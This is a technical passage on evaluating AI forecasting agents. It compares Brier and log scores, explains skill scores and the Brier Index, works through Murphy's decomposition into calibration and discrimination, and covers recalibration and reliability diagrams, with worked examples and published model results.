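If an agent gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens, it needs three correct forecasts of 99% before its Brier score is better than that of a constant 50% forecast, and six before its log score is. If it gave the event 0.1%, it needs three correct forecasts of 99.9% under the Brier score and nine under the log score. If it gave the event 0%, no number of correct forecasts can make its log score better than that of the constant forecast.

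The Brier and log scores also penalize small errors near 0% and 100% differently. If an event has a 1% chance and the agent says 0.1%, its expected Brier score rises by only 0.00008, the same as if it had said 50.9% for an event with a 50% chance. Its expected log score worsens by about as much as if it had said 58% for the 50% event.

The log score is the better choice when someone, such as an insurer that covers rare disasters, will act on the difference between 1% and 0.1%. It also suits betting because, as MacKay shows, when a gambler sizes bets for the fastest growth of their money, the gap between their log score and the bookmaker's gives the growth rate.

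The Brier score is the better choice when a single extreme forecast shouldn't decide a comparison, for example because a software fault can produce a stray 0%. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts that Selten criticized the log score in 1998 for having no lower limit and for reacting strongly to small changes in a forecast. The Brier score is also easier to split into parts for calibration and discrimination.

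Scorers often limit how extreme a forecast can be. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, so the worst possible log score is −6.9. A scorer should set such limits before the test, because one wrong forecast at the limit can noticeably change an agent's average score.

Which agent ranks higher can depend on the score used. In this hypothetical example, two agents forecast the same 100 questions. One is better informed but overconfident, and the other is less informed but nearly calibrated.

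| | Overconfident agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the side it favours | 99.9% | 90% |
| Questions on which that side was wrong | 5 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.35 | −0.28 |

More questions might not settle the disagreement, because proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). All of them put a perfect forecaster first, but they weigh mistakes differently. A user might prefer the overconfident agent if they can correct its probabilities rather than having to act on them as stated.

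Developers also use these scores as rewards when they train agents. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120b with five different proper scores and tested them on 965 questions. All five copies had better Brier scores than the untrained model's 0.186. In the main comparison, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the log-trained copy), and the log-trained copy had the best log score. But when the researchers repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds, the log-trained copies averaged slightly better on both scores. The difference between the two rewards was too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

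Reporting both the Brier score and the log score takes almost no extra work. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least these two and a measure of calibration. If the two scores rank the agents differently, the agents' most confident misses are the first thing to check.

### Why Brier scores from different question sets don't compare

A forecaster who knows only a test's base rate $b$ and says $b$ every time gets a Brier score of exactly $b(1-b)$. The value depends heavily on the questions:

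| Base rate | Brier score from knowing only the base rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |

An agent that scores 0.05 on questions about rare disasters may have no information about any particular one, whereas the same score on close elections would be outstanding.

Paleka and colleagues show with an example that mixing the two kinds of question in one test doesn't help. The test has 50 questions that are like coin flips, with a base rate of 50%, and 50 about rare events, with a base rate of 5%. One agent predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin-flip questions. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but has some skill on the coin-flip questions, where it scores 0.15.

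| | Coin-flip questions | Rare-event questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect foresight on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Some skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The agent with perfect foresight clearly loses, although many users would find it far more valuable. Reaching 0.15 on the coin flips takes real skill but far less than perfect foresight, because an agent can do it by giving one side an 82% probability on each flip and being right 82% of the time.

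The rare events have little effect on the overall score because an agent can gain at most 0.0475 per question on them, 19% of the 0.25 available on a coin flip. Under the log score the share is 29%, so the imbalance is smaller but remains. A test's designer can report the two groups separately or weight them by how much they matter to users.

Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same set of forecasting situations. If agents answered different questions, their scores need to be adjusted for question difficulty or compared with other forecasters' scores on each question, as in Metaculus's peer score.

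### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much an agent improves on a simple reference forecast. For the Brier score, where a perfect forecaster gets 0, the formula is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS_{\text{agent}}}{BS_{\text{reference}}}$$

A perfect agent has a skill of 1, or 100%. An agent as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six older models without search on resolved Polymarket questions. On about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11% to 15%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.234, a skill of −8%. Its score is still better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, so the model could seem to have some skill if it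 weren't compared with the base rate.

These results need some caution. The reference used the share of Yes answers among the test questions. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, so the reference was slightly harder to beat than a real forecast. But three of the four Claude models had training cutoffs later than 30 June 2025 and may have learned some of the outcomes. The exception, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score.

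A skill score means little unless the reader knows the reference forecast. The 31% improvement Wang and colleagues reported for their best agent is a skill score against a constant forecast of 50%. If 30% of the questions in such a test resolved Yes, the agent's skill score against the base rate would be about 18%.

Skill scores don't make different tests fully comparable either, because dividing by the reference score changes how much each mistake lowers the skill score. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score on any question. This lowers the skill score by 4 points if the reference scores 0.25 and by 11 points if it scores 0.09. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies.

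Computing a skill score by dividing the agent's squared error by the reference's on each question, then averaging, can badly distort the incentives. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and the agent believes the true probability is 20%. The reference's squared error is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so an error on a No counts 81 times as much as the same error on a Yes. The agent would get its best expected skill score by forecasting 0.3%. Dividing the agent's average error by the reference's average error greatly reduces the problem. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are still improper in general, but that for the Brier score the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows.

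### The Brier Index

Many readers find a Brier score of 0.086 hard to interpret, and lower-is-better scales confuse some of them. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a different scale for ForecastBench:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{BS}\right) \times 100\%$$

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100%, a constant forecast of 50% gets 50%, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. ForecastBench made the index its main measure in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. At the time of the proposal, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%. The best language models had 0.103 and 67.9%.

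The superforecasters' index of 70.6% is what a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It is not the percentage of questions they got right. An agent that gives 51% and 49% instead would have a hit rate of 100% but an index of 51%.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. A reader objected that on a single question, the square root of the squared error is just the absolute error, which rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. The team published a correction on 5 March 2026 and thanked readers Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti for pointing out the error.

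Taking the square root of a score keeps the results in the same order, but it changes how good and bad outcomes weigh against each other, which matters to a forecaster who doesn't know the result in advance. The effect shrinks quickly as questions are added. For one question with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 100% has the best expected index. For ten independent questions of this kind, the best forecast is about 72% on each. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the effect there should be smaller still.

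The correction didn't change the ranking of the models, because ForecastBench averages the Brier score over all questions before taking the square root. A model with a lower average therefore also has a lower square root and a higher index.

Taking the square root of each question's Brier score before averaging could change how agents rank. Suppose two events both happen. One agent gives each event a 50% chance, and its Brier score averages 0.25. Another gives one event 100% and the other 10%, and its score averages 0.405. Lower is better, so the first agent ranks higher. But the square root of the Brier score on a single question is the absolute error, which averages 0.50 for the first agent and 0.45 for the second, so taking square roots first would put the second agent ahead.

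Converting Brier scores to the index changes the distances between agents. Improving the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, while improving from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4 points. A trend that is straight on one scale is therefore curved on the other. When Kučinskas and colleagues extended straight trend lines into the future, switching to the index moved the projected date for language models to match superforecasters from March to May 2027.

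### Wrong resolutions reward hedging

A proper score rewards an agent for predicting the recorded resolution, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the scorer records 2% of Yes outcomes as No and 2% of No outcomes as Yes. An event with a true chance of 0.1% will then be recorded as Yes about 2.1% of the time, nearly always by mistake, so an agent maximizes its expected score by forecasting 2.1%.

Hedging an overconfident forecast improves its expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the gain is much larger under the log score. If an event's true probability is 2.1%, forecasting 2.1% instead of 0.1% improves the expected log score by 0.044 per question and the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

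Paleka and colleagues worked out the effect on a whole test in a toy model. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the agent knows each of them, and that each resolution is wrong with probability $e$. An agent that reports every probability honestly has an expected log score of $-(\tfrac{1}{2} + e)$. A more cautious agent sets a floor $t$. It reports $t$ whenever the true probability is lower, and $1-t$ whenever the true probability is higher than that. Its expected log score is

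$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + e\right) + t(1+2e) + \ln(1-t)$$

The floor adds $t(1+2e)$ by softening the penalty for wrong resolutions, and costs $\ln(1-t)$ because the agent gives up some deserved credit. The sum is highest where its slope, $1 + 2e - 1/(1-t)$, is zero:

$$t = \frac{2e}{1+2e}$$

If 2% of resolutions are wrong, the best floor for forecasts is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. An agent that knows an event has a 1% chance would score better on this test by forecasting 4% than by forecasting 1%.

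Hedging improves the toy model's score only slightly, from −0.5200 to −0.5192, because few of its questions have true probabilities near 0 or 1. Hedging would help far more on a test full of near-certain questions. Real resolution mistakes are also unevenly distributed. For example, Bosse and colleagues' automated resolvers had the most trouble with obscure events that didn't happen. The 4% floor is therefore not a general recommendation.

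The model shows that anyone using the log score needs to check resolutions carefully. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one set of automatically resolved questions, which is high enough to matter. When an agent has a very bad log score on one question, the scorer should check that question's resolution before drawing conclusions about the agent.

### Multiple-choice and numeric questions

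On a multiple-choice question, the agent divides 100% among several possible outcomes. The log score needs no change, because it uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score uses the squared errors on all the options. MacKay gives an example in which Brazil plays Ghana and wins:

| Forecast for win / draw / loss | Sum of squared errors | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.380 | −0.69 |
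| 55% / 45% / 0% | 0.405 | −0.60 |

The forecast of 55% gave the actual result a higher probability, so it has the better log score. It has the worse Brier score because it put all the remaining probability on a draw. MacKay finds it rather unfair to score the probabilities of results that didn't occur. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) goes further and recommends always including the log score, the only strictly proper score that ignores how a forecaster divided the probability among the other outcomes. With only two outcomes, there is no such division to score, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

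Readers also need to know how the scorer combined the squared errors. Brier adds them up, MacKay halves the sum, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides it by the number of options. Under the last method, an agent that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.25 with two options and 0.09 with ten, so questions with more options can make an agent look better.

Metaculus avoids this with its Baseline score, which rescales the log score for a question with $N$ options:

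$$100 \times \frac{\ln(p) - \ln(1/N)}{\ln(N)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability given to the correct option. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, whatever the number of options. Giving the correct option 50% scores 67 when there are eight options, but 0 on a yes/no question.

For a numeric question, such as next year's inflation rate, the agent gives a probability distribution over possible values. The log score is the logarithm of the height of the distribution's curve at the value that occurred. This height can be close to zero even when the forecast was only slightly off, so Metaculus mixes a small uniform distribution into every forecast to prevent extreme scores.

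The usual alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which takes into account how far the forecast was from the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $x$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the actual value $y$ was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The formula turns the numeric question into a yes/no question at every possible threshold ("Will inflation be at most 2%?", "at most 2.1%?" and so on) and adds up the squared errors, so a lower score is better.

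For example, two agents forecast the number of goals in a match that ends with two. Both give two goals a 40% chance. The first gives 30% each to one and three goals, while the second gives 30% each to zero and six. Both get a log score of −0.92, but the first agent's CRPS is 0.18 and the second's is 0.54. The CRPS suits questions on which a near miss is still useful, and the log score suits questions on which only the exact result counts.

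If an agent names a single value with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so an agent that was certain of four goals would score 2. The CRPS still avoids the problem that absolute error has on yes/no questions, because the agent can give a whole distribution and gets its best expected score by giving the one it believes. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, the CRPS scales with the unit of measurement. A plain average over questions in dollars, goals and percentage points would therefore depend mostly on the questions with the largest numbers, so a scorer has to put the scores on a common scale first.

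## Separating accuracy from calibration

An agent can get a poor Brier score because it knows too little about the events or because it states its probabilities badly. An agent that lacks information needs better research, while one that says 70% when it should say 60% may need only a simple correction. A formula from weather forecasting measures how much each fault worsens the score.

### Murphy's three terms

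The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the formula in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It splits the Brier score into three terms:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

To calculate them, the scorer groups questions that received the same forecast. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ questions, each with a forecast probability of $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of them resolved yes. The base rate over all $N$ questions is $\bar{o}$.

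$$BS = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities an agent gives and how often the events given each probability happen. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent.

Discrimination measures how far the frequency of events in each group lies from the base rate. It is zero when events happen equally often whatever probability the agent gives. It reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, when in each group either all the events happened or none did.

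Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the score of a forecaster who predicts the base rate for every question, so an agent beats that forecaster only if its discrimination is larger than its calibration error.

Meteorologists call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", which is confusing because a high "reliability" is bad.

The proof is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a version of it. Within one group, the average squared error is

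$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

This is the same step that proves the Brier score is proper, with the observed share in place of the true probability. The average of $(p_k-o_k)^2$ over the groups is the calibration error. The other part, $o_k(1-o_k)$, is the error that would remain if the agent had stated the observed share for every group, and its average equals uncertainty minus discrimination.

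### A record of 100 forecasts

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It gives a probability of 20% on 40 of them, and 4 of those events happen. It gives 70% on the other 60, and 36 of those happen. The observed shares are 10% and 60%, and the base rate is 40%.

$$\text{calibration error} = 0.4\,(0.2-0.1)^2 + 0.6\,(0.7-0.6)^2 = 0.01$$

$$\text{discrimination} = 0.4\,(0.1-0.4)^2 + 0.6\,(0.6-0.4)^2 = 0.06$$

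$$\text{uncertainty} = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19. Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same answer:

| Forecast | Outcome | Questions | Squared error on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 4 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 20% | No | 36 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| 70% | Yes | 36 | 0.09 | 3.24 |
| 70% | No | 24 | 0.49 | 11.76 |
| All | | 100 | | 19.00 |

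Perfect recalibration would replace every 20% forecast with 10% and every 70% forecast with 60%. This would lower the Brier score by only 0.01, to 0.18. To do much better, the agent would have to find out which 24 of the 60 events in its 70% group weren't going to happen.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term can be read as an ordinary score or a difference between two. Here the agent scores 0.19, the recalibrated agent 0.18 and the base-rate forecaster 0.24. Calibration error is 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01, discrimination is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06, and uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's score, 0.24. The same subtractions work for other scores, including the log score.

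Murphy's formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same. Many agents give forecasts like 63% or 71.5%, so scorers usually put nearby forecasts into one bin and use the bin's average as $p_k$. The three terms then add up to the score the agent would have got by stating those averages. Suppose the agent had said 65% on 30 of the 60 questions, of which 15 happened, and 75% on the other 30, of which 21 happened. The bin still averages 70% with 36 events, so the three terms still add up to 0.19. The agent's actual Brier score is lower, at 0.1855, because it gave higher forecasts to the likelier events, and the bin's average leaves that out.

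### How luck inflates the calibration error

Suppose an agent forecasts 70% for each of ten independent events, and each does have a 70% chance of happening. The chance that exactly seven happen is only 27%. Any other count gives a calibration error above zero, and the error averages 0.021 over many such sets of ten. A perfectly calibrated agent will therefore look miscalibrated in almost any small record.

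Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard calculation overestimates calibration error, underestimates uncertainty and can be wrong in either direction about discrimination. No split is completely free of such bias, but they proposed a correction that reduces it. The scorer first estimates how much chance contributes:

$$c = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k-1}$$

The sum leaves out groups with a single question. The scorer subtracts $c$ from both the calibration error and the discrimination, then adds $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})/(N-1)$ to both the discrimination and the uncertainty. These changes cancel out, so the Brier score stays the same. For the 100 forecasts, $c$ is about 0.0034:

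| | Standard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| Discrimination | 0.0600 | 0.0591 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.2424 |
| Brier score | 0.1900 | 0.1900 |

The correction removes a third of the apparent calibration error. It would remove more if the scorer had used more bins, because each bin would hold fewer questions.

Even after the correction, luck still affects the estimate from any particular record. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated a forecaster with a true calibration error of 0.034 and drew 100 records of 250 forecasts each. The standard estimate was too high by 0.003 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.001. But both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across records, several times the bias. The corrected estimate can even be negative, although the true calibration error can't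 be. A negative estimate means the record shows no more miscalibration than chance would produce.

### Electing a pope

Calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on an essay by Eigil Rischel. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and a test has one question about each cardinal's chances. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the front-runners wins.

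| | 1% for everyone | Picks out front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

Suppose two forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. The first gives every cardinal 1%, which is perfectly calibrated but requires only counting the cardinals. The second gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the front-runners is elected. The second forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the cardinals at 10% became pope and none of those at 0.5% did, but that forecast is more useful and has the better Brier score.

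The front-runner forecast would have looked miscalibrated whoever won. A conclave elects one pope, so the share of winners among the five front-runners is either 20% or 0%, never 10%. If half of all popes came from such lists of five, 10% would be exactly the right forecast for each front-runner, but it would take many conclaves to show this. The forecaster's Brier score would then average about 0.0095, still better than the score of the forecaster who gives everyone 1%.

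A developer who reports only that an agent is well calibrated therefore hasn't shown that it knows anything about the events. The discrimination term is also insufficient on its own, because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. This forecaster has the highest possible discrimination and a calibration error of 1. Its forecasts would be perfect if reversed, but they would mislead a user who took them at face value.

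### Recalibration as a test

Murphy's calibration error measures how much perfect recalibration would have improved the score on a finished record. An agent can't expect that much improvement on new questions, because the calculation uses outcomes that nobody knew in advance. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the same point about the standard decomposition, which overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. A fairer test is to fit a correction on one set of resolved questions and apply it to another.

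The usual correction is Platt scaling, which works on the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the agent's forecast and $p'$ the corrected one. An $a$ above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and an $a$ between 0 and 1 moves them towards 50%. A negative $b$ lowers every forecast. The scorer chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the best score on the first set of questions. For the record of 100 forecasts, $a$ = 1.17 and $b$ = −0.58 turn 20% into 10% and 70% into 60%.

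Platt scaling with a positive $a$ never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can repair calibration but can't help an agent distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. If a correction fitted on the first set of questions also improves the score on the second, the agent has a consistent fault that its users can correct. If the score improves only on the first set, the correction probably fitted noise or a peculiarity of those questions. If it improves on neither, the agent most likely needs better information.

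Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. A gain of 0.016 is large for a correction with two parameters. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.015 in the test by Bosse and colleagues.

*AIA Forecaster* shows how much the gain depends on where the correction comes from. Its developers averaged ten runs of their agent on each of 498 ForecastBench questions from 2024, then compared several ways of setting the correction:

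| Source of the Platt correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
| Fit on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Fit on the test's other questions, leaving out one at a time | 0.1071 |
| Fixed in advance at $a = \sqrt{3}$, $b = 0$ | 0.1076 |

The gain was 0.0069 when the developers fitted the correction on questions from the same test, but only 0.0036 when they fitted it on a different set. The fixed value, which came from earlier theoretical work, did almost as well as the best fit. It turns 70% into 81% and 20% into 8%. The developers argue that moving forecasts away from 50% helps because language models' forecasts are too close to it, for example 60% when the true probability is 85%.

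Stretching doesn't help every agent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same fixed correction to another set of averaged forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. An event's probability and the probability of its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error on this check rose by 61%. In the worked example, the same correction would also worsen the Brier score, from 0.19 to 0.207, because the agent's 70% forecasts were already too high.

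The multi-agent system in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) needed the opposite correction. The best fit on PolyGym, one of the paper's two question sets, was $a$ = 0.562 and $b$ = −0.508, which turns 80% into 57%. The researchers also fitted the correction on each set and tested it on the other. This gave Brier scores of 0.1632 on PolyGym and 0.2069 on FutureX, compared with 0.1591 and 0.2033 when the correction came from the same set. Using the other set's correction worsened the Brier score by about 0.004 in both cases.

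Even a single agent can need different corrections for questions from different sources. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics, so its developers added a separate shift for each source. They warn that when they held out one forecast to test the correction, forecasts of the same question from other dates could remain in the fitting data, so the correction may already have used the answer. A scorer can avoid this by holding out whole questions.

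### Published components for agents

Bosse and colleagues published Murphy's terms for five models on their 1,499 automatically written questions. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins. The base rate was 29.2%, so the uncertainty term was 0.207 for every model.

| Model making the forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
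| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The models differ mostly in discrimination, which accounts for 0.031 of the 0.045 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with perfect recalibration, Flash would score 0.153, worse than GPT-5's uncorrected 0.149. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 but was less accurate because it discriminated less well. With this many questions in ten bins, chance adds only about 0.001 to each calibration error on average, but a difference as small as 0.003 between two models could still be due to chance.

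All five models' forecasts were too high on average, at between 37% and 42%, when only 29.2% of the events happened. This bias of 8 to 13 points adds at least 0.006 to 0.016 to the calibration error, which is a large part of the errors in the table. Lowering every forecast would probably have helped.

On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues also had GPT-5 research and forecast several smaller questions before Gemini 3 Pro answered the main one. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, entirely because of better calibration. Calibration error dropped from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination worsened from 0.091 to 0.083, so the better score is not evidence that the extra research gave the model more useful information about the events. Platt scaling might have achieved as much without that research, though nobody has tested this on these forecasts.

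In *Foresight Arena*, the language-model agents had low calibration errors, and their discrimination was close to that of the market price or higher. The baseline that draws its probabilities at random had a large calibration error and almost no discrimination. If half the events happen, its expected score of one third is the sum of an uncertainty of 0.25 and a calibration error of 0.083.

The clearest case of good discrimination with bad calibration comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of up to 16 experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. A further experiment, which the models didn't see, determined whether it was. The scoring is the same as for forecasts, although these are not future events. Each of three fields had 2,000 test cases,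 and half of the hypotheses were true.

Igoe and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752, so both tended to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. But neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

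Telling the models to start from a 50% chance improved their calibration modestly but hurt their discrimination. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of models trained for the task without changing how they ranked the cases, but it needed cases with known answers. Training the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved both calibration and discrimination. The most accurate trained version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, but versions that wrote out their probabilities as text had about half its calibration error.

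### Which property a user needs

Someone who acts on a single stated probability needs calibrated forecasts. Agent B's perfect discrimination did not help the firm that bought protection whenever the forecast was above 10%. B's lowest forecasts were 20%, so the firm would buy protection every time.

Discrimination is enough for someone who only needs to rank risks. A city that can afford to inspect 20 of its 200 bridges needs to know which 20 are most likely to fail. If the agent's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, the city will still inspect the same bridges. It needs calibrated probabilities only to decide whether a 21st inspection is worth the money.

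Many tasks need both accuracy and calibration. Igoe and colleagues also had models choose which experiment to run next, based on how much each possible result would change their forecasts. Their trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best of the leading models they tested. They attribute this gain to its calibration, but it also ranked hypotheses better.

A user with plenty of resolved questions can choose the agent with the best discrimination and correct its probabilities afterwards. Without those questions, the user has to take the probabilities as they are, including any calibration error. Moving an agent to a new subject can also damage its discrimination, which is harder to repair than calibration. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its discrimination didn't,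 because it lacked the knowledge to rank the new field's hypotheses by how likely they were to be true.

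## Drawing and reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve, also known as a reliability diagram, can show whether an agent's probabilities are too extreme, too cautious or consistently too high. Murphy's calibration error measures only how miscalibrated they are overall. The curve is simple to draw, but it is easy to misread because with a few hundred questions luck alone produces bumps that look like miscalibration.

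### Building the curve

1. List every forecast as a probability of Yes, with its outcome.
2. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and group them into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. For each bin, calculate the mean forecast and the share of events that happened.
4. Plot that share (vertical axis) against the mean forecast (horizontal axis) and add the diagonal, where the two are equal.
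5. Next to each point, show how many forecasts it contains and an interval for luck.

Plotting each point at the bin's mean forecast is better than plotting it at the midpoint. If every forecast in the 0–10% bin is 1% and 1% of the events happen, plotting the point at 5% would make a perfectly calibrated agent look miscalibrated. Bosse and colleagues draw larger points for bins with more forecasts. The R function *ReliabilityDiagram* returns the mean forecast, observed share, interval and count for every bin.

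*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* distinguishes forecasts that are too certain or not certain enough from forecasts that are generally too high or too low. The table shows how often events might happen for forecasts with each of three such faults.

| Forecast | Overconfident agent | Underconfident agent | Agent that leans towards Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 37% | 20% | 18% |
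| 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 70% | 63% | 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% | 97% | 80% |

An overconfident agent's curve is flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident agent's is steeper. If an agent leans towards Yes, its whole curve lies below the diagonal. A point above the diagonal indicates underconfidence only when the forecast is above 50%, though some authors label every point above the diagonal "underconfident". If events forecast at 5% happen 19% of the time, the point lies above the diagonal because the agent was too sure of a No.

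### How far luck moves the points

If an agent correctly gives 70% to each of ten independent events, three or fewer will happen only about 1% of the time. The point on the curve could therefore fall anywhere from 40% to 100% without indicating poor calibration. With 100 events, the 95% range narrows to 61–79%, and with 1,000 to about 67–73%.

*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) proposed drawing this range on the plot as a "consistency bar". The scorer simulates the outcomes as if the agent were perfectly calibrated, so a question with a 70% forecast comes out Yes in about 70% of simulations. The bar for each bin covers the middle 95% of the results from a thousand simulations, so a perfectly calibrated agent's point would rarely fall outside it by luck.

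A confidence interval, by contrast, gives the range of true rates that fit the observed share. If seven out of ten events happened, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Consistency bars lie around the diagonal and confidence intervals around the observed points, so a plot should be labeled with the one it uses.

Both usually assume that the questions are independent. The dataset in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* has 72,136 yes/no markets, but they belong to only 1,367 events. One event might be the NBA championship, with a separate market for each team. Bars that treated all these markets as independent would be far too narrow.

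Even with correct error bars, the most striking point on a curve calls for caution, because the reader has picked it out of several. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) plots a curve for prices on 178 Polymarket markets. The largest gap is in the 20–30% bin, where the 33 contracts had an average price of 25% but only 12% resolved Yes, which puts the point 1.7 standard errors from the diagonal. If the prices were perfectly calibrated, at least one of ten bins would show a gap of at least 1.7 standard errors about 60% of the time.

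The next table applies this test to Claude Opus 4.5, with 95% consistency ranges calculated from each bin's mean forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models, including this one, 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and published the counts behind each curve.

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Events that happened | Range if calibrated |
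|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 7 | 0–5 |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 6 | 1–9 |
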